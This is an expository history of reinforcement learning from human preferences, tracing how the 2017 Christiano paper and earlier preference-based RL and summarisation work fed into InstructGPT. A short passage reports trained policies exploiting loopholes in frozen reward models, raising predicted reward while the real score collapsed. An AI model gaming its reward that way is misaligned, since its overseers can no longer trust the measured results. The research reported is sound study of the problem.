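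This Heidelberg paper is also easy to confuse with the eBay study from the same year, since both have Kreutzer as first author and Riezler as last. Ziegler and colleagues cite the Heidelberg paper, which has a reward model, while the list of nine works that InstructGPT took over includes the eBay study instead. The introduction to the 2019 paper therefore shares four works with that list, not five, and the list omits the Heidelberg paper closest to RLHF.

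### Did the Darmstadt group get there separately?

In September 2019, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues, a group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt posted a paper with a very similar design. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles, that crowd workers had rated for quality. They first showed that ROUGE is a bad reward because, although it can rank whole systems, it can hardly tell a good summary of an article from a poor one. They tested twelve automatic measures, and only 44% of the summaries that the best measure picked out as good were actually good.

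They then trained a small network to score a summary using only the article and the summary itself, with BERT, a language model from Google, turning the text into numbers. One version predicted the ratings directly. The other was trained on pairs made from the ratings, using the pairwise logistic loss, and did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.505 with human ratings compared with 0.487. Both versions used the same ratings, so the result compares the losses but doesn't show whether it is better to ask people for ratings or comparisons. In a small test on 20 articles, three readers gave an average of 2.20 to summaries from a system trained on the learned reward, and 1.75 to summaries from the same system trained on ROUGE.

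Stiennon and colleagues say that they "follow" Böhm and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues, and describe both groups as fine-tuning language models. That doesn't really fit Böhm and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a system to select sentences and kept BERT fixed. Taken literally, the tracing rule makes the Böhm paper a parent of the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues. But everything the 2020 method shares with the Böhm paper was already in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who call the Böhm paper concurrent work. Stiennon and colleagues therefore probably took encouragement from it more than components.

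Böhm and colleagues relate their idea to inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good behaviour, and cite the Heidelberg group on ratings and preferences. They cite neither the 2017 paper nor Bradley and Terry. Judging by their citations alone, they reached a learned reward without help from the 2017 paper.

That looks less likely one citation further back. Three of the same researchers, Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych, had written *APRIL* the year before. In that system, a user compares pairs of possible summaries of a set of articles, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a ranking of all the candidates. Reinforcement learning then looks for a summary that ranks high, without further input from the user. The system selects comparisons that focus on the summaries whose quality is most uncertain. With simulated users, APRIL worked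 about as well with ten comparisons as the Heidelberg method did with a hundred. Ziegler and colleagues cite the follow-up, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), as a tool that learns a reward for one article at a time.

The 2018 paper cites Bradley and Terry. It describes its system as a case of preference-based reinforcement learning, cites the 2017 paper as another case, and thanks Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth, two researchers in that field, for their comments. So the Darmstadt group knew the 2017 paper, but it didn't credit that paper with the idea in anything it wrote. The Darmstadt and OpenAI reward models probably both came from preference-based reinforcement learning, rather than one from the other.

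| Work | Source of the judgments | Separate reward model? | Cites the 2017 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues (2016) | BLEU | No | Too early |
| Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) | Simulated scores and preferences | No | Too early |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2017) | BLEU with simulated human faults | No | No |
| Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) | Students, plus automatic scores | Yes | Yes, for the pairwise formula |
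| Gao and colleagues (2018) | Simulated users | Yes, a ranking | Yes, as a related case |
| Böhm and colleagues (2019) | Crowd workers | Yes | No, but cites two papers that do |

### A "long history" without references

On their first page, Ziegler and colleagues mention "a long history of work" on learning models of reward from people through interaction, but they cite nothing for it. The three references in that sentence, from 2017 and 2018, support its second half, the claim that researchers had only recently applied the idea to deep learning. The oldest item in the reference list is a 2008 paper on choosing which examples to label, a topic they leave for future work. The list omits TAMER, the early papers on preference-based reinforcement learning, and Bradley and Terry.

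Groups outside OpenAI cited more of this history. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler cite TAMER as well as Bradley and Terry. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2001 virtual assistant that learned from its users. OpenAI's 2019 paper cites both groups' papers, but a search limited to OpenAI's language papers would miss the earlier work they reference.

Three of the eight authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had co-written the 2017 paper so, as with InstructGPT, the gap doesn't mean the authors were unaware of the older work.

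## What did the 2017 paper say it took from earlier work?

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, names earlier researchers whose approach it follows and claims only to have made that approach work on much harder tasks. The InstructGPT paper, though, cites it as the origin of RLHF.

### How the method works

Christiano and colleagues' system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run at the same time. The policy acts in a simulated world and uses reinforcement learning to earn higher scores from the reward model. A program cuts short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person to compare. The reward model trains on these comparisons, which changes the reward that the policy receives.

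Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could pick either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discarded the pair. The written instructions told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

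A comparison covers a whole clip, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. The researchers deal with this by adding up the reward model's scores over the clip. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the Bradley–Terry model gives $\sigma(R_1-R_2)$ as the chance that the person prefers clip 1. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives each clip an extra 5%:

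$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = 0.9\,\sigma(R_1-R_2) + 0.05$$

This allowance limits the effect of pressing the wrong key. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower one. The ordinary pairwise logistic loss would be about 10. With the allowance, it is about 3 and can never exceed $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$, so a single mistake can't distort the reward model much. The loss in the InstructGPT paper has no such allowance. InstructGPT's reward model also gives each response a single score instead of adding up several.

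Christiano and colleagues train three reward models instead of one. Each learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward is the average of their rescaled scores. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each model predict the winner, and picks the pairs on which the predictions differ most. A pair is a good candidate if the models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, whereas if all three give it 90%, the person's answer would probably add little information.

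The method has no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting model. Such a penalty would have helped little, because the policy starts out acting at random. The method does have an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions, so that the policy keeps exploring while the reward changes.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To test the method, the team used tasks that already had a reward and hid that reward from the system. They blacked out the score in Atari games. They also kept episodes from ending early when a robot fell over or a player died, because an early ending would have revealed something about the goal. For comparison, they ran the method with synthetic feedback, where a program that knew the true reward answered the questions.

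On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. These tasks are an easier test of a reward model than they look, because their true rewards are simple formulas. According to a footnote in the paper, a simpler way of learning the reward could have worked on them.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policy did slightly better than with the true reward, which is odd because the comparisons contain no information that the reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. One conference reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying. The conference version of the paper also offers the relative scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus as possible explanations.

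Results were mixed on seven Atari games, each trained with 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the policy beat one trained on the real score. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, but the game gives no points until a car is passed, which rarely happens by luck. The policy trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On most of the other games, human answers worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the method failed completely on Qbert and Breakout, but the paper reports substantial improvement on Breakout, at least with synthetic answers.

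The best-known result is a backflip. Nobody had a reward function for it, so one author watched clips of a simulated one-legged robot and answered about 900 questions in under an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the other announcement, adds that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting flip was less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and a car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. An independent reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, later repeated the Enduro result with human answers and trained a policy to play Pong with synthetic ones.

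The evidence from human feedback is weaker than the evidence from synthetic (program-generated) feedback. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the synthetic-feedback curves average three or five runs. The authors gave the feedback for two of the eight robotics tasks and for all the new behaviours.

Christiano and colleagues put the share of the policy's behaviour that people had to see at less than 1% in the preprint's abstract and about 0.1% in the abstract published in the conference proceedings. The higher figure fits the Atari experiments better, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of a run of 50 million. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes, about 1% of the 70 hours of simulated experience that OpenAI reports. In either case, showing people so little of the behaviour greatly reduces the cost of human feedback.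 Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing, so reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using synthetic feedback. One version did poorly because it collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model learned only from clips of an almost random policy. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips didn't cover, where the reward model's predictions could be badly wrong. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

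Ibarz, Leike and colleagues confirmed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, though a finished model ought to have made the task easier. In three games the new policies exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward went up while the real score collapsed.

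Stiennon and colleagues went against this advice when they froze the reward model, and the KL penalty probably made this workable. In 2017, new comparisons corrected the reward model as the policy changed, whereas the penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. If so, the penalty, which came from research on generating melodies, partly replaced continuous human feedback.

Choosing questions by disagreement improved the results much less. The 2017 paper calls the method a crude approximation and reports that on some tasks it performed worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit and went back to random pairs. *AERO* (2026) still uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to ask for feedback, while *OPRIDE* (2026) calls selecting questions by disagreement between reward models inefficient.

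The team used comparisons rather than scores mainly because people gave more consistent answers that way, although they published no figures for this. They also tested the two methods, using a program to supply either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. Because the scores came from a program, the result has little bearing on the later dispute over human ratings.

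### Whom the authors say they follow

Christiano and colleagues give the most credit to the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour and colleagues, whose basic approach they say they follow. Those papers already contain the central loop, in which a person compares behaviours, a program infers what the person values, and the policy improves accordingly. The differences Christiano and colleagues list are mostly about scale. Their tasks are far more complex, which required different learning algorithms and reward models. They also show people short clips, whereas Akrour and colleagues showed whole attempts at a task, which would have taken about ten times as much human time per comparison.

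Christiano and colleagues say the way they ask people for comparisons closely follows the 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, which also uses short stretches of behaviour. Wilson and colleagues could start both stretches from the same situation, but the two clips in the 2017 experiments almost never do, so a person may be comparing a good move in a bad position with a bad move in a good one. Christiano and colleagues also point out that Wilson and colleagues never tested their method on real people.

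The third borrowed idea is to choose questions where the reward model is uncertain. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes this as similar to the method in a 2014 paper by Daniel and colleagues. It adds that it would be better to estimate how useful each answer is, cites Akrour's 2012 paper for that idea, and leaves it to future work.

Christiano and colleagues credit the loss to Bradley and Terry and describe it as a special case of a rule from the psychology of choice. The Akrour papers, the closest predecessors they acknowledge, supplied other parts of the method but not this loss. Those papers used other losses, according to *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017).

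The 2017 paper cites TAMER and COACH, two interactive shaping methods, mainly for contrast. COACH learns only while the trainer is giving feedback, which wouldn't be feasible for a game that takes thousands of hours to learn. TAMER is closer to the paper's method because it also learns a reward function from people. The conference version lists three differences: TAMER uses ratings instead of comparisons, the person watches the agent live, and its tasks can be learned orders of magnitude more quickly.

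The preprint also says the method could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a robot play a game and both try to maximise the person's reward. In the 2017 version, the person's only moves would be to state preferences. This describes the method after the fact, and none of the method's components come from the framework.

### Scale as the contribution

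After discussing these predecessors, Christiano and colleagues write that their "key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". In the conclusion, they likewise claim to provide the first evidence that existing techniques can be scaled up at a reasonable cost. OpenAI's announcement says that others had already explored machine learning with human feedback, and links to several examples. DeepMind's announcement mentions no predecessors and only contrasts the system with ordinary reinforcement learning, so its readers could easily have thought the whole idea was new.

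One anonymous reviewer for the NIPS conference called the method in the paper by Christiano and colleagues a trivial extension of existing ones. Another found the contribution "rather incremental" and hesitated to accept a paper whose main advance was to use neural networks on harder tasks. The third recommended acceptance and correctly predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention.

The reviewer who hesitated also named a different paper as the most similar earlier work, a 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues on preference-based reinforcement learning. The 2017 authors mention that paper only in passing and don't claim to have used it. The tracing rule follows authors' accounts of what influenced them, even when an expert thinks the result more closely resembles something else. The 2017 authors' account is fairly credible, because naming close predecessors made their paper look less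 original to the people deciding whether to publish it.

Specialists in the older field also saw the advance as one of scale. Wirth and colleagues write in their survey that the 2017 method greatly improves scalability and allows more expressive reward functions, but needs a large number of preferences. The survey's four authors include Christian Wirth, whose work the reviewer singled out, and Riad Akrour, whose work the 2017 team singled out.

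"Only scale" can understate the result, though. Learning to play a video game from its pixels requires a reward model that learns on its own what matters on the screen. A reward model for language needs the same ability, since nobody can list the features of a good answer in advance.

### The reference list, sorted

The preprint's reference list has 45 entries. Sorted by subject, they fall into seven groups:

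| Subject | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour from ratings or comparisons, including what to ask | 13 | 29% |
| Deep reinforcement learning, software and test environments | 9 | 20% |
| Learning from demonstrations, and related ways of learning a reward | 7 | 16% |
| Interactive shaping, including TAMER and COACH | 5 | 11% |
| Using people's preferences outside reinforcement learning | 4 | 9% |
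| Statistics and psychology of choice | 4 | 9% |
| Risks from advanced AI | 3 | 7% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and a few entries could fit in other groups. AlphaGo, for example, counts here as deep reinforcement learning, although the 2017 paper also cites it for its use of human demonstrations. The group on preferences outside reinforcement learning includes a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, and a study that bred playing styles for Super Mario in the same way.

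Three of these groups concern learning from people's ratings, comparisons or live feedback. Together they have 22 entries, almost half the list. If each work is classed by its strongest role in the text, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" builds on four of the 22 (the two Akrour papers, Wilson and Daniel), contrasts its method with the five on interactive shaping, and only mentions the other 13. A program that gave every reference equal weight would therefore count all 22 as ancestors, more than five times as many as the paper acknowledges.

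### Hidden behind one citation

The 2017 paper cites every work in the table directly, and the InstructGPT paper cites the 2017 paper. Of the 45 works, the InstructGPT paper itself cites only Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which gave a reason for the research but no part of the method.

InstructGPT cites two papers for the origin of RLHF, the 2017 paper and a follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, and a reader can easily find the older literature through either one. The follow-up cites 20 of the 45 works cited in the 2017 paper, counting a later version of one, including nine of the 22 on human feedback. It also calls the 2017 paper its "direct predecessor". But a reader who stops at InstructGPT will miss that the 2017 paper credits its basic approach to someone else.

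A work can be two citations away from InstructGPT without having contributed anything to it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues took their way of choosing questions from Daniel and colleagues, but Ibarz and colleagues had dropped it by 2018, and InstructGPT doesn't use it. InstructGPT does use the central loop from the Akrour papers and the Bradley–Terry formula.

The InstructGPT paper cites the conference version of the 2017 paper, which has a shorter discussion of related work than the other version. Its main text cites 41 works and leaves out COACH, the original TAMER paper of 2009, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the book on Elo ratings. A reader who follows InstructGPT's citation would therefore miss COACH and reach TAMER only through later publications. Both versions credit Akrour, Wilson and Daniel, so the main line of descent is the same.

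## What had preference-based reinforcement learning worked out before 2017?

By 2014, researchers had built systems that showed a machine's behaviour to a judge, learned a score from the judge's answers and searched for a policy that raised the score. These systems needed few answers, often fewer than 30. But the tasks were small, and most experiments used a program in place of a human judge.

Christiano and colleagues credit parts of their method to four papers from 2012 to 2014. Those papers follow two from 2011, both published in the same volume of proceedings from a machine-learning conference in Athens.

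### Two starts in 2011

One of the two came from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small, unreliable robots. Nobody could write a reward for a single robot, because the goal was for the whole swarm to achieve. They compare this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets a job done. An expert couldn't easily demonstrate the right behaviour either, and simulating a large swarm accurately took too much computation. But an expert could watch two attempts and say which was better.

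Their method repeats four steps. The robot carries out a policy, and the expert ranks the attempt against earlier ones. The robot then fits a score to all the rankings so far. Finally, it searches for a new policy that has a high score, plus a bonus for behaving differently from before.

To make attempts comparable, the robot sorts its own sensor and motor readings into groups of similar readings. It describes an attempt by the share of time it spent in each group, and the score is a weighted sum of those shares:

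$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the share of time in group $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight learned from the rankings with a learning-to-rank method. Suppose a robot spends 50% of its time in a group with weight −1, 30% in a group with weight 0 and 20% in a group with weight 2. Its score is −0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.1.

This is similar to a modern reward model. If you give every reading the weight of its group and average over the attempt, you get the same score, so the weights act as a reward for each moment. The 2017 paper also scores a clip by adding up a reward for each step, but the rewards come from a neural network instead of a list of weights.

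In the main experiment, a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors had to cross a maze. It reached the goal after the expert had seen an average of 39 policies, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score made the search about ten times as efficient. The "expert" in both cases was a program that measured progress towards the goal. Fitting the score to the numbers inside the robot's neural network, rather than to its behaviour, saved no judgments. This is probably because a tiny change to those numbers can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle.

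Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, started from preference learning, a branch of machine learning that predicts orderings instead of numbers. They objected that the numbers used as ordinary rewards are often arbitrary. The longer version of their paper, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues' *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), gives the example of an earlier study of simulated cancer treatment that set the reward for a patient's death at −60. It's hard to say why −60 is better than −50 or −600. People also judge without numbers. Chess commentators, for example, mark a good move "!" and a blunder "??", and nobody can convert those marks into a percentage of games won.

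Their system learns to rank the available actions in each situation. To get training data, it tries each action from the same situation, follows the current policy to the end of each attempt, and compares the outcomes. For example, if attempts that start with a low dose of a drug end better than those that start with a high dose, the system records that the low dose is better for a patient in that condition. It trains one small model for each pair of actions, so four actions need six models, and the models vote on the ranking. The new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the process repeats.

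The system makes the comparisons itself, without asking a person. In one of the 2012 paper's two case studies, it works them out from an ordinary numerical reward. In the other, the cancer treatment study, it compares outcomes without first turning them into a single number.

The 2012 paper also contains a theory of what it means to prefer one policy to another, which allows for outcomes that nobody can compare. One treatment may shrink a tumour more while another is less toxic. To compare policies anyway, Fürnkranz and colleagues ask how likely each policy is to reach a given outcome or something better. Suppose outcome D is the best, A is the worst, and B and C can't be compared:

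| Chance of reaching | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| exactly A, B, C, D | 10%, 20%, 20%, 50% | 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% |
| B or better | 70% | 50% |
| C or better | 70% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 10% |

The first policy is better because it is ahead on every line below the top one. If each policy were ahead on some lines, the theory would not rank them, and there might be no single best policy.

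RLHF didn't take up this idea. A reward model gives every response a number, so it can rank any two responses, including pairs that a person would refuse to rank. Christiano and colleagues cite the 2012 theory only in passing.

The reference lists support the view that the two groups started independently. Akrour and colleagues cite nothing by the other group in 2011. Both groups' papers came out in the same volume that year, so neither group could have read the other's in print before writing its own. They began citing each other in 2012. By then Akrour's group was testing its new method on the cancer-treatment problem, with a set-up adapted from Cheng and colleagues.

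### Getting more out of each answer

In 2011 the robot chose its next attempt by a rule of thumb that mixed a high score with novelty. The next paper from the same group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012), replaced this rule with a calculation of which attempt would be most useful to show. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the basic approach of two papers, one of which is *APRIL*. A 2018 summarising system of the same name shares only the general approach.

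After a few rankings, many different sets of weights still fit the expert's answers. For each set, the calculation takes either the candidate's score or the score of the best attempt so far, whichever is higher. It then averages the results:

$$\text{value of showing } x = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(J_w(x),\,J_w(x_{\text{best}}))\big]$$

Suppose two sets of weights fit equally well, and the best attempt so far scores 5 under both. A safe candidate scores 6 under both, so showing it gives an expected best score of 6. A risky candidate scores 9 under one set and 1 under the other. Its average score is only 5, but showing it gives an expected best score of (9 + 5)/2 = 7, because the robot keeps its old best attempt if the expert dislikes the new one. The robot should therefore show the risky candidate.

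The formula comes from research on recommending products to customers. A robot has far too many possible weights to average exactly, so the team approximates the average with two fits, one assuming the expert will prefer the candidate and one assuming the opposite.

The tests used the cancer treatment problem and "mountain car", a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A program again gave the rankings, each a yes-or-no answer. After about 15 of them, the method did about as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert's solution at the start. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, in its second round on the cancer problem and after about seven rounds on the car.

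Both methods from Akrour's group make the expert watch whole attempts. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, thought this asked too much of the expert and showed pairs of short clips instead. Both clips in a pair started from the same situation. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, but those for riding a bicycle lasted 300, which is still only a few seconds.

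Wilson and colleagues don't learn a reward. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. If the clips are at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the target behaviour, then

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2-d_1}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ sets how unreliable the expert is, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function in RLHF. With distances of 2 and 3 and $s = 1$, the expert prefers the closer clip 84% of the time. The logistic function would give 73% for the same gap. The program uses Bayes' rule to work out which target policies are probable given the answers, and then adopts the most probable one it has found. It therefore gets a policy directly from the answers, with no reinforcement learning.

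The paper tests two ways of choosing questions. The simpler one draws two policies from those that are still probable and shows their clips to the expert if they behave very differently. The other estimates how much the answer to each question would change the probabilities of the policies, and takes about ten times as much computing. On mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the second method did as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing questions also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a moving cart. It hardly helped with the bicycle or with a swinging two-part robot, which learned from only 25 random questions. In all four tasks, the expert was a program with access to a good policy that the researchers had designed by hand.

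The 2017 team's rule for choosing what to ask had similarly mixed results. The team credits the rule to Daniel and colleagues, but it is at least as close to the simpler rule in Wilson's paper. Under both rules, the program keeps several guesses about what the person wants and asks about behaviours on which those guesses conflict.

### A teacher who makes mistakes

The 2012 *APRIL* method assumes that some set of weights fits every answer, which is reasonable after a dozen answers but not if the expert is careless. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) also learns a linear score but allows for wrong answers. The user watches one new behaviour at a time and says whether it is better than the best one so far, which the user has to remember.

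Let $z$ be the true difference in value between two behaviours. If it is larger than some threshold $\delta$, the user always gets the answer right. Below the threshold, the chance of a right answer falls steadily to 50% when there is no difference. The user may get tired or have a change of mind, or someone else may take over, so the threshold can change from one answer to the next. The system assumes only that it lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum $M$. Averaging over all those thresholds gives

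$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\log\frac{M}{z}\right) \qquad \text{for } 0 < z \le M$$

With $M = 1$, a difference of 0.1 gives a 67% chance of a right answer, and a difference of 0.5 gives 92%. When the difference is 1 or more, the answer is always right.

Akrour and colleagues, whose work was one of the two main precedents the 2017 team followed, considered the rule behind the RLHF loss but chose a different one. They mention two more common ways of modelling such mistakes, including the Luce–Shepard rule, which becomes the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF when there are two options. They preferred their own model because its one setting is easier to interpret. The 2017 team also disagreed with them about easy questions. The 2017 model includes a 10% allowance for random answers however obvious the right answer is, whereas the 2014 model assumes that people never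 get an obvious case wrong.

The most surprising result was that simulated users made more mistakes when the learning system underrated their reliability, even though their simulated reliability hadn't changed. The researchers tested this in a grid with 25 squares, separately varying how reliable the users were and how reliable the system assumed they were. A system that gives little weight to a user's answers learns slowly, so it keeps showing the user poor behaviours that are hard to tell apart. The 2017 paper doesn't repeat this experiment.

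The number of answers was again tiny:

- The grid took 30.
- A humanoid robot 58 cm tall learned to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, with 10 in a simple version of the task and 24 in a harder one.
- Balancing a pole took 2, compared with about 15 for Wilson and colleagues.
- Riding a bicycle took 15, compared with about 20 for Wilson and colleagues.

The comparison with Wilson's results is loose because the two groups set up the tasks differently. In the bicycle task, for example, Wilson's policy chose among five fixed actions, while the 2014 policy could choose any steering force and any shift of the rider's weight.

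*Programming by Feedback* also comes closer than its predecessors to the way RLHF trains a policy. In 2011, the robot found better policies by evolution, which means randomly changing the numbers in its network and keeping the changes that raised the score. In 2014, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the learned score for the grid and the pole. But on the bicycle, the algorithm failed to produce a decent policy from the learned score, and the researchers went back to an evolutionary method.

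### A human rater and a real robot hand

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, agreed that people can judge behaviour they couldn't demonstrate, but thought comparisons wasted the judge's knowledge. A comparison with two possible answers conveys at most one bit. They cited a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who found that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about something that varies in one dimension, enough to tell apart roughly 3 to 15 levels. Ratings can also show how strongly someone prefers one attempt to another. They therefore asked people for numerical ratings and treated them as noisy.

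They learned the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the policy on the predicted rewards. After each round of attempts, the program selected the most promising one for finding high rewards. It requested a rating from the person only if that attempt had not been rated and the prediction was uncertain compared with the usual noise in the ratings.

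In the main test, a robot arm with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a cardboard box filled with metal bars. The reward model's only input was how hard each fingertip was pressing. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials, and the person rated 6 attempts in the first, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. In all three trials, it learned to lift the box firmly without tilting it. The third trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint stopped working partway through. The robot could no longer use the grip it had learned, and the program prompted the person for new ratings as the robot tried other grips.

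The researchers also wrote a reward by hand from the same fingertip forces, and with it the robot learned to pick up the box but didn't keep it level. The learned reward also worked on a new object, a wooden pestle, without further ratings. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues' longer journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (2015), also used ratings.

This is the pre-2017 system that most resembles RLHF, apart from its use of ratings. It has a separate reward model, a general-purpose algorithm that trains the policy on that model, and a real person who occasionally rates attempts. The person rated between 4% and 18% of the attempts, while the 2017 team used judgments on less than about 1% of the policy's behaviour.

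Daniel and colleagues' method also has something like a KL penalty, because its learning algorithm limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the one before it. They chose this algorithm partly because their reward model predicts well only for behaviour similar to what the person has rated, which is close to one of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues later gave for their penalty. But a limit on each step still lets the policy move a long way from its starting point over many steps, whereas the RLHF penalty always measures the distance from the same starting model. Ziegler and colleagues credit their penalty to Jaques's papers, so the resemblance shows that the idea existed earlier, but not that OpenAI got it from Daniel and colleagues.

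### What the 2017 team added

| Feature of the 2017 method | Closest earlier version | What changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of behaviour | Akrour and colleagues (2011) and their later papers; Wilson and colleagues | Little |
| Short clips | Wilson and colleagues, with both clips starting from the same situation | The clips could start from different situations |
| Learned reward | Akrour and colleagues (2014), a weighted sum; Daniel and colleagues, a Gaussian process | Deep neural networks |
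| Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | Akrour and colleagues (2014); Daniel and colleagues | Deep reinforcement learning |
| Choosing questions | *APRIL* (2012); Wilson and colleagues; Daniel and colleagues | Disagreement between three reward models |
| Allowance for mistakes | Wilson and colleagues; Akrour and colleagues (2014) | A fixed 10% of random answers |
| Timing | All of them alternated between asking and learning | Acting, asking and learning ran at the same time |
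| Human judges | Daniel and colleagues, one expert | Contractors with a short description of the task |

Short clips were already in use before 2017, but being able to start them anywhere was new that year. Wilson's approach needs a simulator that can return to any chosen situation and a person to decide which situations are worth asking about. For the bicycle task, Wilson and colleagues started only from positions close to upright, because from most others the bicycle falls over whatever the policy does.

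Akrour's group had used neural networks as policies from the start, with between 37 and 397 adjustable parameters. But its learned scores were always weighted sums of features describing the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues call these features "hand-coded". That fits the 2014 pole task, which uses nine chosen reference points, but it's unfair to the 2012 paper, where the robot builds its features by grouping its own sensor readings and needs no knowledge of the task. However, Akrour and colleagues had warned in 2011 that the number of groups grows exponentially as the grouping gets finer. That growth would make the method unworkable for images from a video game.

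Deep networks required many more answers. The older methods needed between 2 and a few dozen in most tasks, while the 2017 method used 700 for its robots and 5,500 for each Atari game. The older methods needed so few because they had little left to learn. A score based on nine features has only nine weights, so a few comparisons rule out most of the possibilities. A deep network has to learn the features too. Part of the 2017 method's contribution was to show that collecting the extra answers was practical.

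The row on human judges may matter most for what the evidence can show. Of the methods in the table, only Daniel's had clearly been tested on a person's judgments. In a simulated reaching task, the team found that learning was similar whether the ratings came from a person or a noisy program. That is reassuring, but the result covers only one type of task and relies on ratings rather than comparisons. Nobody in this line of work had shown that people without robotics training could give comparisons good enough to learn from.

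### Where the surveys drew the borders

Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Preliminary Survey*, complain that the field still had no common definition of a preference. They propose defining it as a relation between two sequences of situations and actions. This definition covers both of the 2011 approaches that started the field, because a sequence can be a whole attempt, as in Akrour's work, or a single action, as in Cheng's.

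They note that demonstrations contain hidden preferences, since whoever demonstrates a solution presumably prefers it to all the others. They also divide the methods into those that give policies a numerical value and those that only compare policies with one another. Akrour's work is in the first group and Wilson's is in the second. RLHF belongs with Akrour's work under this division, even though its short clips come from Wilson's.

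The much longer survey by Wirth and colleagues in 2017 draws firmer borders, and leaves out three neighbouring kinds of work:

- **Advice.** The system already has a numerical reward, and a person's hints only speed up the learning. The survey's examples include papers by Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER.
- **Demonstrations.** In inverse reinforcement learning the expert supplies the behaviour, whereas in preference-based reinforcement learning the system supplies it and the expert judges.
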